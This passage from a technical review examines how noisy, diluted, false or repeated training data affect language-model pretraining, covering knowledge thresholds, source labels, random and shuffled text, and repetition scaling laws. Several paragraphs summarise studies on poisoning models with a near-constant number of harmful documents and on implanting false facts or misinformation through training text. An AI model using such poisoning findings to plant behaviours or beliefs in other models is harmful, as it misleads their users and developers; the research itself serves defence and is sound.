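The last column of the table shows a simple remedy. Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, and the drop in stored knowledge at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 exposures, the model stored as much as it had after 100 without junk. The model had no explicit signal that the token marked useful text. They suggest that developers could put a web page's domain name in front of its text so that the model can learn which domains are rich in facts.

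Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this on real web text, again from scratch, in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Scrambled domain names worked too, which suggests that the names help mainly by grouping documents by source, rather than by providing information about the source.

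The gain is much smaller than in the biography experiment, as expected, because the main corpus was already heavily filtered and most of its text was worth learning. The result comes from single runs. The type of label also seems to matter. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), fine-grained labels sped up pretraining but coarse ones made no noticeable difference, although Allen-Zhu and Li's marker worked despite being about as coarse as a label can be. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, on artificial languages, models trained with labels did worse when the prompt was short, because they were worse at inferring the hidden source from little context. None of these experiments tested source labels in continued pretraining.

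Useful texts can also interfere with each other. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes a 35-million-parameter model trained on the same invented facts in two formats, biographies and question-answer pairs. It scored nearly 100% on the questions but only 18.8% on the biographies. Giving each format its own set of tokens raised the biography score to 51.5%. Separate tokens seem to work like a stronger version of source marking, making learning easier because the two kinds of text differ from the first token.

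### Thresholds below which the model learns almost nothing

Training longer helped in those experiments, but Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found conditions in which it hardly helps. They mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and varied the mixing ratio $r$, the share of training tokens that came from the biographies. The web pages are noise only in the sense that they contain nothing about the invented people.

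A 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people, recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% or less of the mix. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model with four times as many people, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and then jumped to 80% at a share of 40%. When the share was fixed, accuracy also jumped once the models passed a certain size.

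To test whether the models just needed more time, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer at a ratio $r$ of 0.2. Accuracy was still near zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times. At high ratios, the training needed to reach a given accuracy rose in proportion to $1/r$, as expected from displacement alone. Below a ratio of about 0.4, it rose much faster, and over the last few points it rose faster than exponentially.

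The facts were also few enough to fit in the model. A model with 70 million parameters could store about 140 million bits, at 2 bits per parameter, and the 320,000 biographies contain less than 20 million bits if they are about as informative as Allen-Zhu and Li's.

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds as a packing problem. A model that can hold $M$ bits will, if training works perfectly, spend them wherever they reduce the average loss most. Suppose each fact comes up with probability $p$ within the biography data. One more bit spent on facts lowers the overall loss by $rp$, whichever fact it is. One more bit spent on web text lowers it by $(1-r)$ times the improvement in web loss per bit. That improvement shrinks as the model grows, because a small model spends its bits on the commonest patterns and a larger one is left with rarer ones. If web loss follows the usual power law, $C +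 A M^{-\alpha}$, the improvement per bit is $A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and facts are worth storing only when

$$rp > (1-r)\, A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Below this point, web text is the best use of all the model's capacity, so the model stores no biographies however long it trains. Just above it, storing biographical facts becomes the better use. Because these facts all have the same value, they all become worth storing at the same point, so accuracy jumps instead of climbing gradually.

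The argument also implies that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall with model size M as $1/M^{\alpha+1}$. To check this, the researchers varied how often groups of biographies appeared and found the frequency below which each model failed to recall them. They expected an exponent of 1.283 based on the web loss and measured 1.152. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Published models in the Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families show a similar trend on questions about Wikipedia topics, using page views as a proxy for frequency, though the slope differs between families.

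The packing argument may also explain why extra exposures helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models but not these models. Each junk person in the earlier experiment appeared so rarely that storing their details was worth far less than storing a useful fact. The best solution therefore still included the useful facts, and the model reached it slowly. When the filler is educational web text, the best solution for a small model leaves out the biographies.

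Real corpora won't show such clean jumps, because each fact has its own threshold, which depends on its frequency and difficulty. The average score may rise smoothly even while individual facts switch from unlearned to learned.

### The same effect in continued pretraining

Gu and colleagues repeated part of the work on pretrained models. They took a 410-million-parameter Pythia model from partway through its original training and continued training it on a mix of Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and general text from the Pile, a public corpus. Each run lasted up to 32 billion tokens. To limit forgetting, they stopped a run early if its loss on the Pile rose by 0.05.

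At ratios of 0.1 and 0.15, the model learned the biographies slowly. At 0.2, the loss on the Pile hit the limit after 20 billion tokens, and the model still did poorly on the biographies. The developer of a small model may well struggle to solve both problems at once, because general text protects old abilities but also dilutes the new material.

Throwing away a random half of the biographies while keeping the ratio at 0.1 let the model learn four times as many facts. The same number of training tokens now covered half as many people, so each fact appeared twice as often. Discarding half also helped a 1-billion-parameter model trained with invented biographies at a ratio of 0.2, raising its accuracy by about 30 points.

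A small change in the amount of useful text can determine whether a model trained from scratch learns from it. With all of the invented biographies in the mix, a 410-million-parameter model scored near zero. With a random 25%, 50% or 56.25% of them, it scored 23.5%, 37.5% and 39.8%. The 23.5% score is close to the maximum, since that model saw only a quarter of the people. When the researchers kept 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy was again near zero.

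Where rewriting is possible, condensing facts is better than discarding some of them. Gu and colleagues condensed each Wikipedia biography into a short line with the name, birth date and occupation, and added these lines to the data without changing the mixing ratio. Adding lines equal to 10% of the original biography tokens gave a fourfold improvement, and 30% gave a twentyfold improvement. The lines contain no new information, but they state the facts in fewer tokens, so each fact appears more often in training. However, they cover only the facts that the researchers chose to condense.

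In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) find that when the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can hold, accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow. The shortfall is worse when some facts appear more often than others. To reduce it, they prune the data, using only the training loss to choose what to remove. Extra facts can therefore hurt a small model even when they are all true and relevant.

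### Why a large enough model might absorb the noise

Mohri and colleagues give a simple mathematical model in which noise stops mattering once capacity is large enough. They offer it as an after-the-fact explanation of their filtering experiments, which trained models from scratch and found that larger ones performed better on unfiltered text.

A linear map from an input vector $x$ to an output vector $y$ stands in for the language model. Its size is its rank $r$ (a different $r$ from the mixing ratio above), the number of independent input-output patterns it can represent. The data come from $k$ tasks, and we can think of some as useful and the rest as noise. Task $i$ appears with probability $p_i$ and has a single pattern, $y = u_i (v_i \cdot x)$ plus random error. The crucial assumption is that inputs from different tasks lie at right angles, so we can always tell from the input which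 task it belongs to.

Their Proposition 7.1 gives the lowest expected squared error that a map of rank $r$ can reach:

$$\sum_{j > r} \sigma_j^2 + \text{the random error}$$

The numbers $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ are the singular values of the combined patterns, weighted by how common their inputs are. In the simple case where the outputs of different tasks are also at right angles, each task has one singular value, and its square is the task's frequency times the average squared size of its signal. The map keeps the $r$ largest and loses the rest. If $r$ is at least $k$, the sum is zero and the noise tasks do no harm.

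Suppose a useful task has frequency 0.1 and signal 4, and two noise tasks have frequencies 0.5 and 0.4 and signals 1 and 1.5. The product of frequency and signal is 0.4 for the useful task and 0.5 and 0.6 for the noise tasks. A rank-3 map learns all three, but a rank-2 map learns only the two with the largest products, so it drops the useful task even though that task has the strongest signal when it appears. If a filter removes half of the noise, the useful task's frequency rises to 0.18 and its product to 0.73, which is now the largest, so the rank-2 map learns it.

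The ranking resembles the packing argument of Gu and colleagues, in which frequency times value decides what a small model learns. But the proposition assumes unlimited data and perfect separation. It describes the best possible solution, not how long it takes to reach, so it leaves out any learning lost when noise displaces useful text. Real noise can also be hard to separate from useful text. A page that looks like a medical article but gives wrong doses has the same kind of input as a good one, so extra rank can't separate them.

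### Learning that fades between exposures

Besides having limited capacity, a small model can miss rare material because updates from common material erase what it learned. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a mixture of regression tasks. They withheld one rare task for a set number of steps, then reintroduced it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks briefly learned the task after each batch, but updates from the common tasks erased it before the next one. Wide networks retained more of it each time and built on it.

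Their explanation is that a wide network has room to learn the common tasks almost completely, after which those tasks produce only weak updates that interfere little with other tasks. They also trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary text with new tasks inserted, and only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Interference of this kind would explain why, in Allen-Zhu and Li's results, junk that the model never stored still slowed its learning. Repetitive junk would stop interfering once the model had learned it.

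The closest large-scale test is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a set of models built to study memorisation. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. The same book passages, biographies and test questions were inserted into both corpora, each with a fixed number of copies between 0 and 256. On nearly all tests, the 8-billion-parameter model needed more copies to memorise the inserted text when the corpus was larger. Each passage had the same number of copies in both corpora, and the surrounding text was of good quality, so neither displacement nor low-quality text explains the difference.

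Timing also mattered. When the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end. When they inserted the texts only during the last quarter, the model retained more than when the texts were spread throughout training. This suggests that the extra 400 billion tokens did harm partly by spacing the copies further apart. Memorising particular passages is a narrow test, though, because a model can forget them and still keep a general skill learned from many different documents.

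### When the number of documents matters more than their share

Dilution does not weaken everything a model learns. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that models learned some unwanted behaviours from a nearly constant number of harmful documents, regardless of their share of the corpus. This held for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and they saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

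The corpora in that study grew along with the models, whereas Wei and colleagues enlarged the corpus for a model of fixed size. Since larger models learn from fewer copies, the two results are less contradictory than they look. Even so, a model may still learn from text that makes up a small share of its corpus, so a developer can't count on a large corpus to prevent a small amount of harmful text from having an effect.

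### Which explanation fits which project

Displacement applies to every run with a fixed budget, and is the first explanation to suspect when the run is too short to cover the useful text several times. The threshold account applies when a small model has to learn many separate, rare facts. In that case, source labels or condensed restatements are likely to help more than extra training. When the model is large and the noise is easy to recognise, the rank result is the better guide, and the main harm from noise should be the compute it uses up.

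Diluting useful text may have different effects in continued pretraining, but researchers have barely tested this. A pretrained model has already learned the common patterns of web text. By Huang and colleagues' reasoning, more such text should produce weak updates and little interference, so ordinary web noise may do less harm than it does in pretraining from scratch. But earlier knowledge already takes up some of the model's capacity, and learning new facts can mean forgetting old ones, as the rising Pile loss in Gu and colleagues' runs suggests.

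In the Portuguese experiments, only the larger model gained from filtering, though one might expect small models to gain most. A possible explanation is that a model must see a fact a minimum number of times to learn it, and that this threshold is higher for small models. The facts behind the exam questions may have been too rare for the small model in both corpora, but frequent enough for the larger model in the filtered text only. The small models' very low exam scores fit this explanation, but it remains a guess because Almeida and colleagues did not measure how often each fact appeared.

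## Which kinds of noise do harm?

Noise does the most damage when it looks like good text but continues differently than good text would. In most experiments, random strings and scrambled pages do little besides waste compute, while a small amount of false, well-written text can change a model's answers. The experiments on random and scrambled text trained models from scratch, but some of those on false statements started from pretrained models. The evidence about continued pretraining is therefore most direct for false statements, which are also the most harmful kind of noise.

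### Five kinds of noise

| Kind of noise | Example | How easy it is to tell from good text |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Hash codes, pages decoded with the wrong character set | Very easy |
| Degraded text | A page with its words in scrambled order | Easy after a few words |
| Boilerplate | A bank branch's address and codes, then a loan advertisement | Usually easy |
| True but off-topic text | A football report in a medical corpus | Easy, from the subject |
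| False text that looks good | A well-written article with the wrong drug dose | Hard or impossible |

In next-token prediction, the input is the text so far. Noise can change which inputs appear in the corpus or what follows a given input. Statisticians call the first change covariate shift. For example, adding football reports to a medical corpus adds new inputs but doesn't change what follows "The usual dose of ibuprofen is".

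False text changes what follows a given input in the training data. If 30% of the sentences that begin "The capital of France is" continue with "Copenhagen", then the model with the lowest possible training loss gives Copenhagen a probability of 30%. Using a larger model or training for longer only brings the prediction closer to 30%. With football reports, by contrast, a model with enough capacity can learn both subjects without compromising on either.

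Mohri and colleagues propose that this distinction explains why unfiltered web text did so little harm to their models. They expect language models to be robust to changes in the inputs but harmed by wrong continuations.

### How much error can extra data carry?

A much simpler problem shows when extra data with a consistent error is still worth having. Suppose we estimate an unknown mean from $n$ clean samples with variance $s^2$. The average of the samples has an expected squared error of $s^2/n$. Now we add $m$ samples with the same variance, all of them shifted by an error $b$. The expected squared error of the pooled average is

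$$\frac{s^2}{n+m} + \left(\frac{mb}{n+m}\right)^2$$

The extra samples shrink the first term, which comes from chance, but the second term comes from the shift, and more shifted data makes it larger. Pooling beats the clean samples alone only if

$$b^2 < s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

With $s^2 = 1$, 100 clean samples and 900 shifted ones, pooling reduces the error only if the shift is below about 0.105. The clean samples alone give an error of 0.010. Pooling lowers this to 0.003 if the shift is 0.05, but raises it to 0.033 if the shift is 0.2.

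The largest tolerable shift shrinks as the amount of clean data grows. With 10,000 clean samples and 90,000 shifted ones, it is about 0.0105. When the clean data already gives a good estimate, more data can improve it only slightly, so even a small bias can outweigh the benefit. A pretrained model is in a similar position with facts it has already learned well.

Extra samples do much less harm when their errors are random rather than systematic. If the clean samples have variance $s^2$ and the extra ones have variance $t^2$, pooling helps whenever $t^2 < s^2(2 + m/n)$. In the example with 100 clean and 900 extra samples, pooling would still help if the extra samples had almost 11 times the variance of the clean ones.

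Unlike an average, which is one number for all the data, a language model can make different predictions for different inputs. The shift $b$ therefore matters only for noise that the model can't distinguish from good text.

### Random errors and consistent errors

A classical result gives the price of random errors in a yes-or-no classification task. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, credits it to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird. If a random share $q$ of the labels are flipped, a classifier with true error rate $R$ disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

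$$q + (1-2q)R$$

As long as $q$ is below one half, the better of two classifiers still disagrees with the noisy labels less often, but the gap between them shrinks. For example, if two classifiers have true error rates of 10% and 20%, they disagree with the data 26% and 32% of the time when 20% of the labels are flipped, which narrows the gap from ten points to six. With 40% flipped, they disagree 42% and 44% of the time, a gap of two points.

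The number of examples we need to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so a noise rate of $q$ multiplies the data requirement by about $1/(1-2q)^2$, which is 2.8 at 20% noise and 25 at 40%. Ten times as much noisy data is therefore equivalent to about 3.6 times as much clean data at 20% noise, but only 0.4 times as much at 40%.

The formula comes from a worst-case guarantee and holds only if the errors are independent of the inputs and of each other. An adversary who can choose both the input and the wrong label is far more dangerous. Diochnos shows that no algorithm can then guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ for every distribution of inputs unless the corrupted share of the data is less than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. For a target of 5%, that limit is about 4.8%, and no amount of extra data raises it.

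Binary labels are a hard case in one respect, because every error gives the same wrong answer. In text, errors can be spread across many wrong answers, so the right one is still the most common. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on maths problems with contradictory solutions. When each problem came with one correct solution and four random wrong ones, an 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution a probability of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency alone.

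Errors that all followed one false rule got no such discount in the main experiments. With equal numbers of correct and false solutions, the model split its probability almost evenly. When the false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons. (One false rule of a different design did lose a little ground at equal frequency, so consistency may not be the whole explanation.)

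### Random strings

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on 8 billion tokens of web text. They added random tokens until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the corpus. Loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

These models trained for roughly 25 passes over the corpus, so the random tokens mostly replaced repeats of the clean text. That makes the noise look less harmful than it would in a short run.

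To explain the small effect, Ru and colleagues assume that noisy and clean passages never share a beginning, so the noise adds new inputs without changing what follows the clean ones. A model could fit the noise better only by losing some accuracy on clean text, and it would gain very little from fitting random tokens. Under this assumption, they prove that a small enough share of noise does not change which model is best for the mixture.

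Their theory also predicts that more predictable noise should do less harm. When they drew token numbers from a narrow bell curve instead of the whole vocabulary, the loss on clean text was indeed lower than with ordinary random noise. But linear classifiers built on that model averaged 69.8% on four text-classification tasks, compared with 71.1% for ordinary noise and 71.2% for no noise. The deficit disappeared when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier, so it may come mostly from how the model arranged its information.

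*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* gives figures for much noisier and shorter runs. Its 160-million-parameter models were trained from scratch on C4, a cleaned web corpus, with some training sequences replaced by random tokens. The table shows their loss on clean text.

| Share of random sequences | After 10,000 steps | After 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
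| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

Here the noise replaces clean text, so part of the harm comes from training on less clean text. A 20,000-step run with 50% noise contains about as much clean text as a 10,000-step run with none. The noisy run has a loss of 3.656, which is 0.029 higher than the shorter clean run's 3.627 and 0.150 higher than the loss of a clean run of 20,000 steps. The reduction in clean text therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the harm. This share is approximate because each run lowered its learning rate on a schedule fitted to its own length.

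Some of the remaining harm may come from models learning to process the noise. During training, the models' attention (the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens) increasingly linked random tokens to other random tokens. Models first trained briefly on synthetic sequences with some structure did this less. After 10,000 steps at 50% noise, they reached a loss of 3.761, compared with 3.818 for models without this step.

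Random noise can also make a training run fail. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens inside documents, often drawing them from a set of only five. Hash codes are similar because they use few characters. In some runs the loss rose sharply and stayed high, which did not happen in any of the 20 clean runs at each model size. Failure was more likely with a smaller set of noise tokens, a higher share of noise, or a deeper network. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs with only 5% noise.

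These failures qualify the reassuring result of Ru and colleagues, who drew noise from the full vocabulary and trained much smaller models. Zhang and colleagues did not normalise the attention inputs, a common way to stabilise training, so the failure rates may not apply to models that do.

### Shuffled documents

In their injection experiments, Mohri and colleagues kept all of a 670-million-token pool of unfiltered web text and added junk to it. The junk was either strings of invented words, each three to eight random letters long, or further web pages with their words in random order. In the most extreme mixture, the shuffled pages were eight times the size of the pool, so only about a tenth of the corpus was normal documents.

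The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with any amount of random strings or shuffled pages, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. With random strings, the larger models came close to the loss they reached on the pool alone. With shuffled pages, the 330-million-parameter model did better than on the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens in every mixture except the largest, where it was still improving when the runs ended.

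Shuffled pages retain some information. Even with its words scrambled, "The capital of France is Paris" still puts "France" near "Paris". Adding shuffled pages also reduced repetition. By 11 billion training tokens, the model trained on the pool alone had trained on each page about 16 times, while a model given twice as much shuffled text as normal text had trained on each page five or six times. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits.

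The shuffled pages did harm in one place, the first token of each document. When Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on that token alone, the model trained with shuffled text lost its advantage. A normal page tends to begin with certain words, but a shuffled page can begin with any of its words. No earlier text shows which kind of page it is, so the same empty input has two different sets of continuations. A few words later the model can tell the pages apart, and the problem goes away. The researchers don't expect larger models to avoid this failure, but they consider it minor because most uses involve more than a few tokens.

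### False text that looks like good text

If wrong continuations are the main danger, it matters how common they are on the web. Mohri and colleagues ran a small check using questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. For each question, they found web pages containing its keywords and had a language model, GPT5-mini, judge whether each page supported or refuted the known answer.

| Subject | Supporting pages per question | Refuting pages per question |
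|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Most of the matching pages neither supported nor refuted the answer. Among those that did either, between 0% and 8% refuted it, depending on the subject. These low rates are encouraging for textbook facts, but the researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, and such subjects probably attract fewer careless or dishonest pages than, say, diets or vaccines.

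They also derive a formula for when a filter helps. It treats a model's prediction as a vote among training texts similar to the input. Let $P$ be the share of those texts with the correct continuation, and let $\rho$ be the rate at which the filter keeps wrong texts divided by the rate at which it keeps correct ones. Filtering then lowers the loss on the correct answer by

$$-\log\left(P + (1-P)\rho\right)$$

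If 93% of the similar texts are correct, even a perfect filter gains only 0.07. If half are correct and the filter keeps wrong texts half as often as correct ones, the gain is 0.29. A filter that judges only writing quality may keep correct and wrong texts at the same rate, in which case $\rho$ is 1 and the gain is zero. If the wrong texts are better written than the correct ones, such a filter makes the model worse.

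*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested the effect of false statements by continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, written in many styles. It varied the share of statements that gave a plausible false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. With 10% false statements, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. The largest model had the highest rate, about 64%, so greater size did not protect against false statements.

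The corpora in that study contained only statements about the chosen facts. In a real corpus, false statements about any one fact would be a tiny fraction of the text, but the ratio of false to true statements about it could still be high.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested a lower concentration using Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, 24 of whom had been charged over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the posts, mixed into neutral text so that they made up 1.76% of the tokens. Afterwards, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires said people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text alone. The count ranged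 from 2 to 8 of 12 answers per run, but was always higher than in either control.

A general benchmark could easily miss this kind of damage. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities, and its MMLU accuracy fell by 4.39 points. Training on matching true statements lowered accuracy almost as much, with a drop only 0.31 points smaller. Nearly all of the general decline therefore came from the narrow training, and the effect of the falsehoods showed up only in questions about the altered facts.

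*Believe It or Not* (2025), which studied how to implant false facts by training on synthetic documents, found little sign that models discount claims from dubious sources. It mattered most that the documents agreed with each other and stated the false fact directly. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions making the claims mattered less.

### Do the from-scratch results carry over?

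The reassuring results on random and shuffled text will hold in continued pretraining only if a pretrained model can recognise the noise at least as well as a model trained from scratch. This seems likely, because the pretrained model has already trained on ordinary text. The run must also be long enough to cover the useful text despite the noise. Mohri and colleagues' models benefited from shuffled pages only after many passes, but many continued-pretraining runs make only one or two. Training must also stay stable, which may be easier at the low learning rates that developers often use for continued pretraining.

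The noise must also not disturb what the model already knows, which is the hardest condition to check. The random-string and shuffled-text experiments could not measure this because their models were trained from scratch and had no earlier abilities to lose.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from real low-value text in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They continued pretraining four instruction-tuned models on Twitter posts, mixing junk and control posts in different proportions while keeping the number of tokens roughly constant. In one version, the junk posts were short and very popular, and the control posts were long and had no likes or shares. In another, a language model sorted the posts by content quality. All the models then received a little more instruction tuning. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on difficult school science questions with step-by-step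 reasoning. The model scored 77.2 before any of this training.

| Definition of junk | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and popular | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Low-quality content | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |

Posts with low-quality content did no visible harm until they made up the whole corpus, so replacing a fifth of them with better posts was enough to protect this score. Short, popular posts did more damage as their share rose. The corpus used to test them had only about 1.2 million tokens, so even a small amount of text can do a lot of damage to a pretrained model.

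Many of the new mistakes came from skipping reasoning steps. Short posts plausibly taught the model to stop early, which would be a change in what follows a given input even if every post were true. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Xing and colleagues found that a post's popularity predicted the overall decline better than its length did. Further instruction tuning and training on clean text recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

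## How often can a small corpus be repeated before a larger one is better?

A strict filter leaves less text, so a training run of a given length has to repeat it more often. If a filter keeps a tenth of a pool, the model makes ten passes over the filtered text in the time it would take to go through the whole pool once. The evidence, mostly from models trained from scratch, suggests that about four passes do very little harm, that ten can be worthwhile with stronger regularisation, and that 15 to 20 can be worthwhile if the repeated text is a small part of a larger mix. A corpus of a few million tokens stops being useful long before a big run ends, however good its text is.

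### What a repeated token is worth

One way to price repetition is to convert repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed the usual formula in 2023:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left(1 + R\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/R}\right)\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $r$ is the number of passes, and $R$ is a constant fitted to experiments. The first pass counts in full, and each repeat adds a little less than the last. The total cannot exceed $U(1+R)$, no matter how many passes are made.

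The value of $R$ depends on the training setup. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.8 for its own runs with ordinary settings, 14.0 with stronger regularisation, and 23.8 from refitting the formula to the 2023 runs. The table shows what a corpus is worth under each value, as a multiple of its unique tokens.

| Passes | R = 7.8 | R = 14.0 | R = 23.8 |
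|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 3.49 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
| 10 | 6.34 | 7.64 | 8.49 |
| 17 | 7.80 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| 40 | 8.75 | 14.1 | 20.2 |
| Upper limit | 8.8 | 15.0 | 24.8 |

Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, and found that four passes over the same data gave almost the same loss as fresh text for the same compute. Four passes are worth about as much as 3.5 to 3.8 passes of fresh text. The rule that data can be repeated about four times comes from this result. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the gains in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments remained meaningful up to roughly 16 passes and ended at 40.

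The rule compares repeated text with fresh text of the same quality. Someone choosing a filter is instead deciding between repeating good text and training on fresh text that is worse on average. In that case, repeating the good text well past four passes can still be better.

In the worked example from the start, the filtered corpus had 0.9 billion useful tokens, and the pool had 1 billion, diluted tenfold. After 20 billion training tokens, with $R$ at 7.8, the useful text in the filtered corpus is worth about 7 billion fresh tokens, and the useful text in the pool about 1.9 billion. The pool doesn't catch up until about 180 billion training tokens, by which time the model trained on the filtered corpus has gone over it 150 times. If the filter had thrown away half of the useful text, the pool would catch up at about 55 billion.

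Nobody should believe the figure of 150 passes. The formula produces it because it lets repeated text become worthless but never harmful.

### When more passes make a model worse

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes runs in which repeating a domain too many times raised the loss, both in fine-tuning and with general pretraining text. Formulas of this kind predict that the loss will level off instead.

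Lovelace and colleagues measured the damage by training hundreds of models from scratch, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes. They describe the loss of a model with $N$ parameters as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(Ur)^{\beta}} + P\,(r-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The equation's first term is the loss that no model can avoid, and the second is the added loss from having a small model. The third falls as training goes on, with repeated tokens counted the same as new ones. The last is the added loss from overfitting, which grows with every repeat, and faster when the model is large for its corpus. On runs with more than one pass, the equation explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

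Lovelace and colleagues estimate $P$ at 0.023 with ordinary settings. Each repeat therefore adds 0.023 to the loss for a model with 400 million parameters and a corpus of 400 million tokens. The last two terms add up to 1.05 after one pass, 0.65 after four, 0.59 after eight and 0.67 after sixteen. About eight passes is best, and sixteen would take twice as much compute and produce a worse model.

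Stronger weight decay moves that point. Weight decay shrinks all the model's weights slightly at every step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise particular passages. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced $P$ by about 70%, and in the example the best number of passes rises from eight to about 14. The stronger setting gave a higher loss when the text was not repeated, so it is worth using only in runs that repeat the text many times.

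### Ten passes over the best tenth

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) directly tested the trade-off between filtering and repetition, also with models trained from scratch. They compared RefinedWeb with a smaller corpus, DCLM-baseline, which holds the tenth of RefinedWeb's documents that a quality classifier scored highest. With the same number of training tokens, models trained for ten passes over the small corpus did better than models trained for one pass over the large one, provided that they raised the weight decay.

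The table gives the small corpus's average score on 22 tasks, for models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens.

| Passes | Unique tokens | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252B | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 126B | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | about 50B | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | about 25B | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Going from one pass to ten worsens the result by 0.061 with the default weight decay and by 0.027 with the best weight decay for each number of passes. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes, which would mean tripling it for ten passes, but doubling it worked better in their own table.

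They also found that the small corpus could usefully be repeated more times when the run had more training tokens per parameter. But they warn that if data is far scarcer than compute, repeating the strict corpus many times will probably work less well than making a couple of passes over the looser one.

Filter quality matters as much as the number of passes. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) trained 350-million-parameter German models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each.

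| Corpus | Unique tokens | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web pages | 100B | 1.0 | 34.35 |
| Coherent pages | 100B | 1.0 | 36.48 |
| Informative pages | 65B | 1.5 | 38.04 |
| Educational pages | 33B | 3.0 | 38.62 |
| Pages passing all three filters | 28B | 3.6 | 39.24 |
| An outside team's filtered set | 21B | 4.8 | 33.14 |

The strictest of Aynetdinov and colleagues' own filters did best, and its lead persisted in runs of up to seven passes. The outside team's set did worse than random pages, which Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute to the weaker models that team used to judge quality. Its documents were also shorter, averaging about 300 tokens, compared with 1,150 in the best set.

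The filtered sets had a small advantage unrelated to quality, because each corpus had its own tokenizer. The tokenizers built on filtered text used about 5% fewer tokens for the same German words, so 100 billion tokens covered slightly more text.

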